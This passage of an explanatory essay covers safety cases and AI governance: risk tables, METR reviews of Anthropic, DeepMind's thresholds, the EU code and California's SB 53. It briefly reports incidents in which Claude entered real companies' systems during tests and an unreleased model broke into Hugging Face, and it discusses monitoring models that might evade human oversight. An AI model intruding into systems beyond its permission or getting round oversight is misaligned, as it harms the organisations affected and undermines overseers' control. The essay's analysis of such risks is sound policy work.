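| Chance that the model is capable of causing a catastrophe | 50% | 1% |
| Chance that such a model is misaligned | 1% | 20% |
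| Chance that safeguards then fail | 20% | 50% |
| Risk from today's model | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk from a later model that is certainly capable | 0.2% | 10% |

The company and the reviewer agree about the risk from today's model, but their estimates for the later one differ by a factor of 50. The company can carry on much as before if its own estimate is right, but if the reviewer is right, the company needs far better monitoring and alignment tests before it trains the later model. Today's low risk gives it time to develop them. Anthropic's real argument does begin with limits on what its models can do, so the actual disagreement is about how much its other claims add.

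A similar disagreement affects the threshold for AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since the previous report. A threshold can only change what a company does if somebody decides that a model has reached it, and Anthropic writes, applies and can revise its own threshold.

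METR's reviews also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the reasoning, as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

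Outside access can still reveal faults. In July, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three cases in which Claude had entered real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff assembling material for METR then found records the search had missed, which contained the January incident. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as bad. Writing a safety case for a critical reader can likewise lead staff to notice missing evidence.

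### Google DeepMind's thresholds

Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, defines critical capability levels at which a model could do serious harm without extra safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. The company also extended this practice to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. This makes sense because such a model could do harm inside the company even if it is never released.

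Alert thresholds set below the critical level give some warning. When a model reaches one, committees such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. In principle, engineers can then improve the safeguards before a later model reaches the critical level, so the framework could reward early work. But an alert depends on tests of a model that already exists, and the company doesn't need a safety case while it judges the model to be below the critical level. This gives it a reason to put more effort into arguing that a model is below that level than into showing that a powerful one is under control.

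The published safety argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro was about what the model couldn't do. Its outside reviewers couldn't tell whether the argument had influenced the release, so it provides no evidence that such arguments affect DeepMind's decisions.

Internal use of AI models is a weak point across the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four took part voluntarily, months before the Hugging Face incident showed what an unreleased model could do. A safety case that a company reviews only before a public launch would come too late to address this risk.

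### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning severe risks that could spread widely. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing those risks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). For each model, the code also calls for a report that justifies in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable. The company must state the conditions under which this justification would no longer hold and describe how it decided to go ahead.

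That is very close to requiring a safety case. The conditions resemble Toulmin's rebuttals, which many safety arguments leave out. For example, a company that writes that its justification depends on monitoring has told the AI Office what to ask about if the monitoring fails.

California's law, SB 53, concentrates on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses internally. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, but the state doesn't have to find them convincing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government the power to check what they say. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar legal frameworks. One of the writers of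 *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the paper has joined OpenAI.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must argue | That the model's systemic risks are acceptable | No particular conclusion |
| What it must disclose | A framework and a report on each model, to the AI Office | A framework and summaries of risk assessments, to the public |
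| When the document about a model is due | By the time the model goes on the market | By the time the company releases the model |
| Whether an official must accept it before release | No | No |

Both SB 53 and the code set their main deadline at release, so a company can comply by finishing a document at the end of development. The code covers more of the development process than SB 53 does. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks at intervals while they build a model, and to continue only if they themselves judge the risks acceptable. ONR can delay the construction of a reactor until it has seen an adequate argument, but neither SB 53 nor the code gives an official a comparable power.

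SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. This gives a published promise some force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. If a company says it "may consider" stopping training when a model passes a particular test, instead of committing to stop, it can keep training without violating its framework.

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as a pause, and didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most scored close to zero on looking for risks nobody had identified yet.

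These scores measure what companies promised in writing, so a careful company whose document lacks detail would score badly. They also predate OpenAI's guidelines, which do specify who holds a veto. Still, the companies could improve their frameworks a great deal by adopting one another's commitments. A framework that combined the strongest written commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

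Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to the companies than to anyone trying to hold them to account. The usual complaint about safety cases is almost the reverse, that regulators can use them even when engineers ignore them. A vague framework can leave engineers free to improve their methods quickly or to do nothing, and outsiders can't see which is happening.

### Separate documents for regulators

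The new laws have led companies to write separate documents for regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European code. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a compliance framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding terms on the use of models inside the company. Amodei defends both the framework and the policy change on grounds of flexibility.

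Having two documents can be acceptable if inspectors can compare them. The danger is that a company makes firm promises only about the risks that the law mentions. OpenAI's compliance document covers the models it has released, but covers internal use only where models might get around human oversight. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and most of OpenAI's changes afterwards concerned internal training and testing.

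A law could reward safety work done during development by requiring dated evidence of it along with the final report. A regulator could ask which hazards the developer identified before training, which objections its staff raised, and what it changed in response. Companies could still invent a story afterwards, but records made at the time would be harder to fake than a summary. If OpenAI's staff followed its guidelines, each training run would leave such records in the form of a safety case, a dissent report and a reply.

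Competition is harder to deal with, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals. Much the same problem made Anthropic want flexibility. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) described OpenAI's proposal that all leading developers stop at agreed levels of capability until they can show that their safeguards are adequate. Each company would then know that its rivals had to stop at the same points. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI left open where the first threshold should be and what evidence a developer would need to pass it.
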